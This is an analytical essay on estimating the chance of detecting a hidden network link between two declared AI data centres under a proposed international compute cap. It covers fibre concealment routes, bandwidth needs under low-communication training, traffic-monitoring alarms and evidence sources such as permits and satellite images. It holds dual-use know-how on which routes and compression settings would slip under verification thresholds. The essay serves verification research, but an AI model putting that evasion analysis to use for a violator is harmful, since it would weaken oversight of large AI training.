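# Estimating the chance of detecting an undeclared network link between AI computing sites

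## What is an undeclared link, and what would its detection probability measure?

Companies train the largest AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres to work as one computer. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit this kind of training, but none is in force. Such an agreement could include a per-site cap, which limits the computing power allowed at any one site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data centres that exceed a computing or networking limit among the violations that states would want to detect.

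An undeclared link is a data connection between two AI computing sites that the agreement requires the operator to report and that the operator hides. It provides a way around the cap on site size, because two sites that each stay within the limit can together train a model that would otherwise need a larger site than the cap allows. The verifier is whoever checks compliance, whether an international body or another state. The violator is the state or company that builds or uses the link. How likely the verifier is to find the link depends partly on the verifier's tools and partly on what counts as finding it.

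### Why a cap on single sites fails

At each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters (the adjustments are called gradients), and update the model. The chips do not all need to be in one building. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes data parallelism, in which each site keeps its own copy of the model and processes a share of every batch. The sites calculate their gradients separately, exchange them, and apply the same combined update, so the copies stay identical.

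The amount of data that sites must exchange constrains training across them more than the distance between them does. A signal takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, so 100 km adds half a millisecond each way, while each batch takes about five seconds in Epoch AI's example of a very large training run. Low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, eases the data constraint.

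Developers already train models across multiple data centres openly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, quote Google's account of training Gemini Ultra on chips in multiple data centres. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated optical network that joins the company's new AI site near Atlanta to its sister site in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). Microsoft says it links the sites because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

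Two linked sites at the cap then have twice the permitted computing power, and more sites can be added. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s (an NVIDIA data-centre chip) and gets them from 20 data centres with 5,000 each. A cap of 5,000 chips per site would not prevent this run.

Today's preference for single campuses is weak evidence about what developers would do under the agreement. Splitting a run across sites adds points of failure and a good deal of engineering work, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus for as long as they can find the power for it. But a per-site cap would rule out the large campus, so even developers who would never otherwise have built a second site would have a reason to want one.

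### When do two sites count as one?

An agreement with a per-site cap needs a test for when two sites count as one. The closest thing to one in the literature is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty's basic unit is the covered chip cluster, which is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

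Chips form a networked cluster under the draft if any one of these conditions holds:

- they sit in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between separate hosts, meaning separate server chassis, exceeds 25 Gbit/s;
- somebody has networked them to perform workloads together.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because they wanted a speed below that of AI hardware interconnects but above almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so that ordinary people would never break the rule by accident. The last condition covers slower connections but is much harder to apply, and MIRI acknowledges that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable." An inspector can read the capacity of optical equipment off its label, but whether sites are "networked to perform workloads together" depends on how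 the connection is used, and an operator can deny that use.

All of this is a proposal. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The 16-chip line triggers a duty to declare a cluster and submit it to monitoring. It does not cap the size of a site, and a declared site may be far larger. The draft restricts the size of training runs instead. Two big declared sites would each already be covered clusters, with or without a link between them, but a hidden link would violate the duty to register. Every state must file a list of its covered clusters with the location, type, quantity and "associated interconnects" of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. On a natural reading, that includes a cable from one site to another. An agreement with a per-site cap could use the bandwidth test to decide when two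 sites count as one, and the register to make an undeclared link a violation in itself.

### Fibre, and three ways to get it

Long-distance data travels as light through strands of glass. A fibre pair is two strands, one for each direction. Each pair carries many wavelengths of light at once, and each wavelength is a separate channel. Epoch AI assumes 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s, or about 51 Tbit/s per pair. At that rate, one channel carries 32 times MIRI's threshold of 25 Gbit/s, so a violator could cross the threshold using a small fraction of a single pair's capacity.

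Installers usually pull fibre cable through conduit, a buried pipe. Digging is the laborious part, so owners tend to install more fibre than they need, and much of it sits idle. Dark fibre is fibre that carries no light until its user attaches equipment. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* traces much of the unlit cable in the United States to the telecom boom of the 1990s, when companies laid it and never connected it to anything. Carriers lease dark fibre as a standard product. Verizon's *Dark Fiber* defines the unit as two unlit strands with no transmission equipment attached.

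The violator therefore has three concealment routes. It can lay a new cable, which requires a trench, a crew and probably permits. It can use existing conduit or dark fibre, either pulling a cable through a pipe already in the ground or taking over idle strands and fitting equipment at both ends. Or it can buy carrier capacity, which is transmission on a telecom company's existing network. USAC's *Fiber*, a guide from the body that administers American subsidies for school and library internet connections, makes the same division among commercial options: self-provisioned networks, leased dark fibre and leased lit fibre. A customer who leases dark fibre pays separately for the equipment that lights it, while one who leases lit fibre pays a recurring fee to a provider that owns and runs everything.

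It is reasonable to expect construction work to reveal a link that needs new cable, but much less so for a link using fibre that has been in the ground since 1999. People who are optimistic about detection often consider only new cable. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, for example, argues that linking sites would take huge amounts of fibre and hence large construction projects that are easy to track. But Microsoft reports in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that its openly declared AI network uses both newly built fibre and fibre that it had acquired years earlier and repurposed.

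### Two sites, 100 km apart

Suppose an operator has two declared sites 100 km apart, each with exactly as many chips as the cap permits. The operator secretly links them and trains one model across both. The verifier watches both sites for two years, starting when work on the link begins. The period is two years because Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that if a treaty had slowed hardware and software progress, a training run could usefully last about that long before a later run with better technology overtook it.

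In this case, the operator has declared every chip. The serial numbers match the register, the buildings are where the declaration puts them, and the power draw fits the number of chips. A search for hidden chips would correctly find nothing. Most thinking about verification, however, concerns hidden hardware. Rahman, for example, studies a developer who scatters thousands of chips over many small sites below the reporting threshold, and counts chip tracking among the best countermeasures because scattered training wastes computing power and so needs more chips in total. Chip tracking does not help detect a link between two sites whose chips are all declared. The memory limit that MIRI added to its definition in 2026 to deal with small hidden clusters does not help either.

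*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. The first is accounting for the use of known data centres, and the second is ruling out hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Finding an undeclared link belongs to the first task, so a verifier could rule out every secret facility and be no closer to finding the link.

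Unlike someone hunting for secret facilities, the verifier knows where both ends of the link must be. Inspectors can visit them, either on a routine inspection (a scheduled visit to a declared site) or on a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit made because of a suspicion). But every data centre has legitimate fibre running to customers, carriers and the operator's other buildings, so finding a cable is not enough to establish a violation.

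### Three different chances

People use "the chance of detection" for at least three quantities, and the numbers can be far apart.

One is the chance of a cue if a link exists. A cue is a signal that makes the verifier suspect a link, such as an unexplained trench on a satellite image or a purchase of optical equipment that fits nothing in the declaration. Another is the chance of confirmed detection if a link exists, where confirmed detection means a cue followed by evidence strong enough to act on. The two are related by simple multiplication:

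P(confirmed detection | link) = P(cue | link) × P(confirmation | cue and link)

Suppose a hidden link has a 60% chance of producing a cue within two years, and the verifier can confirm half of such cues. The chance of confirmed detection is then 30%. An analyst could correctly report either figure as the detection probability, depending on whether detection means finding a cue or confirming the link. Nuclear-test monitoring routinely makes this kind of distinction. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) lists detection, location, identification, characterisation and attribution as distinct capabilities of American monitoring systems. When a seismometer registers a tremor, it has detected an event, but analysts must still determine whether it was an earthquake or a bomb and, if it was a bomb, who was responsible.

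The remaining quantity is the chance that a link exists, given what the verifier has seen. A government wants to know this when an analyst brings it a suspicious image, or when two years have passed with nothing to report. The other two quantities are not enough to calculate it. Bayes' rule also requires an estimate of how common hidden links are and the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that a signal points to a link where there is none. If hidden links are rare and innocent trenches are common, a verifier with a 60% chance of a cue can receive one and still be right to think that there is probably no link.

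The term "detection probability" properly applies to the first two quantities. It is the chance that an existing link is found within a stated period, and anyone who quotes it should say whether they mean a cue or a confirmed detection.

### Size, route and period

A detection probability is incomplete unless it specifies the size of the hidden link, its concealment route and the period of watching. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives, as an example of a performance target, the required probability of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material within a given period. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out. The agency also analyses acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which a state could get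 weapons material. Amount, path and time in nuclear inspection correspond fairly well to the three specifications for a hidden link.

Detection probability depends on the size of the link because bigger violations leave more traces. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* computes an inspection scheme's detection probability over a range of diverted amounts, from zero to two significant quantities. Links vary in size by much more than that. The enormous run in Epoch AI's example needs about 120 fibre pairs between neighbouring sites and about 240 large switches at each site, while a link of one wavelength needs one pair and a small amount of equipment at each end. The natural counterpart of the 8 kg significant quantity is the smallest link that makes joint training worthwhile, and a verifier's ability to find links ten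 times that size is only weak evidence that it could find this one.

The detection probability rises with the length of the period, even if nothing else about the verifier changes. Suppose a link over dark fibre has a 3% chance of producing a cue in any given month, independently of the other months. (This figure and those that follow are illustrative.) The chance of at least one cue after n months is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which is 17% after six months and 52% after two years. Rahman also notes that the chance of getting caught accumulates as an illicit operation goes on, and that this pushes violators towards shorter runs. Timing matters to the verifier too, because if the training run takes 100 days, a cue in month twenty comes too late to stop it.

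A new cable is most likely to be detected early on. Suppose four months of digging carry a 50% chance of a cue and each of the next twenty months carries a 1% chance. The chance of a cue is 59% over the whole two years, but 18% if the clock starts only when the cable begins to carry data. The two years for the pair of sites 100 km apart therefore start on the first day of work. The new cable should not be averaged with the other routes, because the violator does not pick a route at random. It will favour whichever route it thinks the verifier watches least, as far as it can afford to.

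A detection probability also needs to be accompanied by a false-alarm rate, because a verifier that accused every pair of sites would catch every hidden link. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers submitted numerical goals in 1977 for the significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false-alarm probability, all as provisional guidelines rather than requirements. A usable claim about a hidden link might, for example, state the probability of confirmed detection within two years of the first work on a link of a given capacity, over leased dark fibre between two declared sites 100 km apart, along with the false-alarm rate per pair of sites per year.

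## How much capacity would a hidden link need?

Training the same model on the same chips across two sites can require a link of 32 Tbit/s or one of about 0.1 Gbit/s. This 300,000-fold difference depends on how often the sites exchange updates, how much they compress them, and whether the chips keep working while the data travels. A verifier needs to know which link it is looking for, because the larger one requires fibre and racks of optical equipment, while the smaller one could run over an ordinary business internet connection.

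### The calculation

The required capacity is the amount of data in one exchange divided by the time allowed for it:

capacity = (parameters × bits per gradient) ÷ seconds allowed

A model with one trillion parameters has one gradient per parameter, and at 16 bits each the gradients total 16 terabits. (Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew when it wrote its study, has two trillion parameters.) Each site sends 16 terabits to the other on its own strand, so the two transfers do not compete. Adding chips at a site affects the required capacity only if it shortens the training steps.

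Suppose a step takes 10 seconds. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses the same step length in an estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

If the chips stop and wait for each exchange, the operator will want it to be short. An exchange that takes half a second, or 5% of the step, requires 32 Tbit/s. Epoch AI allows the same share in its own design. If the chips start on the next batch while the last update is still in transit, the exchange can take the full 10 seconds and needs only 1.6 Tbit/s, although each update then arrives a step late. If the sites exchange updates only once every 100 steps, they have 1,000 seconds and need 16 Gbit/s. Also compressing the updates by a factor of 150 reduces this to about 100 Mbit/s. For comparison, Rahman gives the average American internet connection as 310 Mbit/s down and 57 Mbit/s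 up.

| How the sites exchange updates | Time allowed | Rate needed each way | Share of a 51 Tbit/s fibre pair | Multiple of 25 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, chips wait | 0.5 s | 32 Tbit/s | 63% | 1,280 |
| Every step, chips keep working | 10 s | 1.6 Tbit/s | 3% | 64 |
| Every 100 steps, chips keep working | 1,000 s | 16 Gbit/s | 0.03% | 0.64 |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 150 times | 1,000 s | 0.1 Gbit/s | 0.0002% | 0.004 |

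The last column compares each rate with the bandwidth threshold of 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's draft treaty. Two sites that exchange uncompressed updates every step far exceed it. They fall below it if they wait more than 64 steps between exchanges, since sending 16 terabits over 640 seconds takes 25 Gbit/s. Below the threshold, only the draft's vaguer test of the connection's purpose applies.

These are average rates, and the capacity of the installed equipment may be much higher. If a violator uses one 800 Gbit/s channel to carry 16 Gbit/s of traffic, the link's rated capacity breaks the 25 Gbit/s rule even though its traffic is below the limit. To keep the rated capacity below the limit too, the violator would have to install slower equipment or buy a slower service.

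### How much can one fibre pair carry?

Epoch AI's figure of 51 Tbit/s per pair is a planning assumption, not a measurement over 100 km. A commercial link of similar length carries less per pair. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that joins two data centres 83 km apart over 12 strands of leased dark fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. WhiteFibre measured 111.2 Tbit/s in tests and now offers 136 Tbit/s. Twelve strands make six pairs, so each pair carries about 19 to 23 Tbit/s, or half that in each direction if the company's total counts both directions.

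The lower figure may only reflect how many channels the company chose to install, but it is a reason to treat 51 Tbit/s as optimistic until an optical measurement supports it. At WhiteFibre's rates, a violator whose chips wait for every exchange would need two pairs, or perhaps four, instead of one. The other three arrangements in the table still fit easily on a single pair.

The same system shows that the link in the running case would require only ordinary engineering. The system's two sites are almost as far apart as the hypothetical pair at 100 km, it runs on dark fibre from an established supplier, and its tested capacity is more than three times the 32 Tbit/s that the most demanding arrangement needs.

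### The upper extreme, and what companies do now

Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design shows how large an openly built network might be. It places data centres near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and joins them with 4,800 km of fibre. The data centres would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and train a model of 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days, using 100 times as much computation as was used to train Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

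The same formula gives the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that batches larger than about 1.1 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) would bring sharply diminishing returns. At that batch size, the training data would be enough for about 1.8 million steps, and each step could take just under five seconds if training is to finish in 100 days. If the exchange takes 5% of that time, it must finish in a quarter of a second. The gradients come to 1,152 terabits, so neighbouring sites need about 6 Pbit/s (6,000 Tbit/s) between them, which is 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. At 51 Tbit/s per fibre pair, the design needs about 120 pairs.

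A violator has little reason to build a network this large. It needs nearly 190 times the capacity of the one-trillion-parameter case because the model is 72 times larger and the exchange must finish in less than half the time. Detection estimates based on a network of this size would greatly overstate how easy hidden links are to find.

Present-day multi-site training lies between these cases. Lockwood's notes on multicluster training, which collect the companies' own statements, describe how Google trained Gemini on groups of 4,096 chips, with each group holding a copy of the model. Lockwood also quotes Microsoft's claim that its network for AI data centres supports up to 400 Tbit/s, and reports that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5. At 16 bits per gradient, each exchange in NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter test comes to 5.4 terabits, about a third of the running case.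 The practice is spreading. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are all targeting networks that join clusters across regions.

These companies have good reason to buy plenty of capacity, since fibre is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre and idle chips are expensive. Their networks are therefore a poor guide to the smallest link that would work.

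### Training with fewer exchanges

Most low-communication training descends from DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each site starts from the same parameters, θ₀, and trains its own copy for a number of steps, H, without contacting the other. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved. For two sites, A and B, the combined change is

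Δ = ½ [(θ₀ − θ_A) + (θ₀ − θ_B)]

Both sites treat Δ as an ordinary gradient and apply it to θ₀ with a second optimiser, which carries momentum over from earlier rounds. They begin the next round from the result. This produces better models than simply averaging the two copies. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original work used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

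Plain DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak. The link is idle for 100 steps and then must carry 16 terabits at once. If the chips wait and the operator again accepts a 5% delay, the exchange has 50 seconds and needs 320 Gbit/s, well above the 25 Gbit/s line. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) lowers the peak by splitting the parameters into fragments and synchronising each fragment at a different time, while the chips keep training. The 16 Gbit/s figure depends on spreading the traffic in this way. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that overlapped synchronisation with training but did not split the parameters into fragments, and training broke down within about 900 steps.

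*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a Google system in which groups of chips train independently and send fragments to a central synchroniser, which does not wait for slow or broken groups. Each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps. In the largest comparison with ordinary data parallelism, on models of 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for the ordinary method, and 55.3 on image benchmarks, against 56.2. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres with one-second steps, the ordinary method needed 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s when it sent 4-bit values.

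With those settings (an exchange every 24 steps, at 4 bits per value), the one-trillion-parameter model would need about 17 Gbit/s. This is almost the same as the table's figure for 100 steps without compression, so a violator could get below MIRI's line using a method that Google has already tested on smaller models.

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google also used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls the speed comparison "somewhat contrived". It favours the new method because Google had not reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, as a company would for a serious one. For a verifier, the important result is that the run worked at 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

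### Covenant-72B and the limits of compression

The largest demonstration of training over ordinary internet connections is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The participants synchronised every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 values they sent only the 64 largest, at 2 bits each, and added the unsent remainder to the next update. This last step seems to matter a great deal. When the Decoupled DiLoCo Team cut its values to 2 bits without it, the model's error rose by 32%, compared with 0.09% at 4 bits.

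The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the slow connections.

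The compression ratio depends on the precision of the original values. Lidin and colleagues report compression of more than 146 times, which Rahman rounds to 150 for a simulator of distributed training. The published settings come to 896 bits per block (64 values, each with 2 bits of content and 12 bits to mark its position). That is 146 times smaller than a block of 32-bit values but only 73 times smaller than a block of 16-bit values. The running case starts from 16 bits, so Covenant's method would need 0.2 Gbit/s at 100 steps between exchanges, or 0.7 Gbit/s at the 30 steps that Covenant used. The table's 0.1 Gbit/s assumes somewhat better compression than anyone has shown at this scale. All three rates are far below 25 Gbit/s.

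The reported connection speeds are also hard to reconcile with the reported times. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up for each participant, and 70 seconds of communication after every 20 minutes of computing, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. But at the published settings, one update for this model is about 16 gigabits, which would take over two minutes to upload at 110 Mbit/s. The connections may have been faster than stated. Whatever their speed, uploading 16 gigabits per 21-minute round averages only about 13 Mbit/s per participant.

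Covenant-72B is a small model by the standards of the leading companies. Rahman puts its training at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI's 2025 review found that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models. The gap exists mainly because these projects have to gather chips from volunteers and small companies. A violator with two full-size declared sites already has the chips, so the gap is only weak evidence that the method would fail for the violator.

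### What would the violator lose?

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them wastes some of the work. In Epoch AI's review, going from one group of chips to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. The loss should be smaller with two sites, since it grows with the number of copies.

Rahman's simulator breaks the loss into parts and multiplies them together. The penalty for infrequent exchanges grows with the logarithm of H, the number of steps between exchanges. For a 250-billion-parameter model, it leaves roughly 1 − 0.05 log₁₀ H of the computing power, or 90% at 100 steps. Compression by a factor of 150 reduces it by another 1%. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned from different data. In one simulated run, two groups of chips train a 91-billion-parameter model at an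 overall efficiency of about 80%, synchronising every 18 steps.

If the 80% figure carried over, two linked sites would do the work of 1.6, and the violator would still have 60% more effective computing power than the cap allows. The figure may not carry over, because the experiments behind the simulator covered only models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. The penalties shrank as models grew, which suggests that a one-trillion-parameter model would do better than 80%. Nobody has published a test at that size.

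### A 1 MB/s alarm

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether a limit on bandwidth could expose training of this kind. They connected two machines, each with two GPUs, by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet and installed software on both to count the data passing between them. The limit was meant to let the operator serve a finished model to users but not train a new one. Serving a model needs little traffic between machines because each copy answers its own requests.

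Ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model sent about 2 gigabytes per second between the machines, while text generation sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation was the heaviest permitted use, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the alarm just above that, at 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s).

They then tried to evade it with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the connection was idle most of the time. But each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm. A violator could flatten the bursts with Streaming DiLoCo, but a large model's traffic would still be hard to keep under the limit. Even at 0.1 Gbit/s, the one-trillion-parameter run sends 13 times as much as the alarm allows. The sites would have to wait about 1,300 steps between exchanges to get below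 the limit, compared with 500 in the original DiLoCo work.

The result depends on the software measuring the traffic. It counts only traffic through network ports where somebody has installed it, so it would miss a second cable from an unmonitored port. The proposed procedure requires the operator to attest that the monitoring covers every link between machines, but a violator with a hidden link would lie about this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the operator's hardware. A verifier could fix the spoofing problem with tamper-resistant equipment, but it would still have to find the unmonitored port before installing that equipment there.

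The threshold would also have to be much higher for a whole site. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU serving a large language model produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second, at roughly two bytes each. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, this adds up to 16 Gbit/s of legitimate traffic with customers, the same rate the two sites need to synchronise every 100 steps. The verifier could not distinguish the two by total volume and would have to look at where the data goes. Even then, two sites under one owner have innocent reasons to exchange backups and copies of models.

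### Is bandwidth still worth policing?

The 2023 American executive order on AI, revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for computing clusters above a certain processing speed if their networking exceeded 100 Gbit/s (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ansari also cites software that identifies AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Its accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

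Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue for limiting traffic between machines. Training a large model in the ordinary way needs around 100,000 times as much of this traffic as serving it does, so a limit can be far above what serving needs and still far below what training needs. The software that enforces the limit is cheap, takes a few weeks of engineering work to install, and does not read the content of the traffic. An operator could in principle stay under the limit by training more slowly, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to make training about 100 times slower.

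Rahman thinks bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring would probably be ineffective. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a verifier can see only its volume and route. Rahman's simulated training runs exceed 10²⁵ operations with less than 40 Mbit/s per group of chips. The operator can also add pauses, vary the rate or route the data through intermediaries without slowing the training. Lower bandwidth increases the hardware needed, but not by enough to stop a determined developer.

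Much of this disagreement arises because the two studies cover different connections, so both can be right. Rahman considers small groups of unregistered chips behind ordinary broadband lines, where nobody can install a counter, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider a known cluster whose operator has agreed to monitoring. They agree that better low-communication training is the main threat to limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that their result may not hold for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. Most of the computing there goes into generating the attempts, which needs little communication.

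Two declared sites with a hidden link fall between these cases, because the verifier can reach both buildings but does not know about the connection. Monitoring every port that inspectors can identify is worthwhile, because it forces the violator to tamper with the counter or use another port. A capacity threshold is a much weaker way to define a link. At 25 Gbit/s it misses methods that Google has already tested, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch almost every data centre's internet connection.

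Each reduction in capacity also removes something a verifier could find. At 32 Tbit/s, the violator needs at least one fibre pair and 40 channels of 800 Gbit/s, with an optical transceiver at each end of every channel (80 in total). At 1.6 Tbit/s, it needs two channels and four transceivers. At 16 Gbit/s, it can use a small fraction of one channel or buy the capacity from a carrier as a routine business service. Douillard describes 2 to 5 Gbit/s as achievable over data centres' existing connections. At 0.1 Gbit/s, the violator may need no trench, fibre lease or new equipment, because the updates can travel as encrypted traffic over internet connections that both sites have declared. The verifier would then have to work out what those connections were carrying.

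## What can each source of evidence reveal, and how often does it err?

A hidden link leaves traces when somebody builds it, when somebody installs equipment at its ends, and while it carries data. The traces depend on the concealment route. For the two sites 100 km apart, they would be roughly these:

| Stage | New cable | Existing conduit or dark fibre | Carrier capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Permits, a trench, crews along the route | At most a crew at manholes and some digging near each site | None |
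| Installation | Cable and optical equipment arriving | A lease or purchase; optical equipment arriving | A service order; perhaps one more port in use |
| Operation | Light in an undeclared fibre; two sites training one model | The same, plus any lease payments | Traffic and bills at the carrier; two sites training one model |

Chip activity is the only trace common to all three routes. Most published error rates are for other tasks, such as how often an analyst finds a data centre or a detector recognises training, so they apply only partly, if at all, to detecting a hidden link.

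### Permits, leases and carrier filings

A company usually needs a permit before it digs across public land, a dark fibre lease starts with a contract, and a carrier sends bills for as long as it provides service. Records can therefore provide a cue at any stage and could in principle cover all three routes.

In practice the verifier would get much less. Many authorities publish permits, but leases and service orders are private contracts, which the verifier would see only if the agreement obliged carriers to hand them over. Even then, the violator could have an unrelated firm sign the lease, or could lease fibre to a building near the data centre and connect the last stretch itself. Fibre the operator owned before the agreement took effect would produce no new lease. If the violator is a state, it may also run the permit office and own the carrier.

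Most of what the verifier finds in these records will be innocent, because utilities dig routinely and data centres have ordinary reasons to lease fibre. A lease for fibre running directly between the two declared sites would be close to proof of an undeclared link if it were missing from the register, but a careful violator would not sign one.

Permits also show what a company asked to build, which may differ from what it built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the available permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. Financial audits have a similar weakness. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's cash flows add up, but note that it could forge the documents. A fibre lease would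 also be a small item in the accounts of a company that runs large data centres.

None of these records has a published error rate for finding hidden fibre. The nearest figure is for whole data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites, so 15% is not a success rate, but it does show that a serious search of public sources can leave most chips unlocated.

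### Satellite and aerial images

Images are most useful during construction. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirmed it. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". At Colossus, the study's second site, photographs from a specially commissioned flight exposed the extra turbines, though satellite images could have shown them too.

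The study shows that images can contradict a company's account, but it gives no error rate, and two sites are too few to estimate one. The analyst knew where both sites were and was looking at buildings and generators. A cable trench is probably harder to spot because it is far narrower and crews fill it in soon after laying the cable.

The Ajman images also show how easily an analyst could mistake another line on the ground for a cable trench. The free image from October 2024, with ten-metre pixels, shows a dark line across disturbed ground. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road. Water and gas pipes, power cables and ordinary telecom cables would all produce similar lines, and even a perfect image of a cable trench would not show who will use the cable.

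Searching a whole route takes more imagery than watching a building. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. If the verifier does not know the route and has to search a band 20 km wide along the 100 km between the two sites, one pass over those 2,000 km² would cost about $30,000 at the lowest price and $600,000 at $300 per square kilometre. The verifier would have to repeat the pass often enough to catch the trench while it was open, and clouds would spoil some of the passes.

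For dark fibre, an image might show a van beside a manhole. For carrier capacity there is nothing to photograph.

One measured result for satellite images comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to pick out data centres, described by Koopmanschap and Barten. It found every facility in its sample with a power capacity above 10 MW and missed all four below that. This is a single analysis, and Koopmanschap and Barten stress that it assumes nobody is trying to hide the building. It also tests the ability to find data centres, which the verifier does not need here because the operator has declared both buildings.

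### Transceivers, amplifiers and switches

Equipment tracking means following optical equipment from the factory to the site, and it works at the installation stage. It could catch a link over new cable or dark fibre, because the violator needs its own optical equipment to light the strands. It would miss most purchases of carrier capacity, which rely on the carrier's equipment.

Even a 32 Tbit/s link needs only 80 transceivers, while a large AI site uses thousands to connect its own machines. The type of equipment narrows the search somewhat, because much of what connects machines inside a building cannot reach another city. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives 100 metres as the limit for one common standard. But the operator also needs long-distance equipment for its declared connections, and it can use the spare transceivers it keeps for them on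 a hidden link.

Nobody has published an error rate for tracking optical equipment. The closest evidence comes from investigators who used trade and procurement records to check compliance with American export controls on AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Companies without the proper credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

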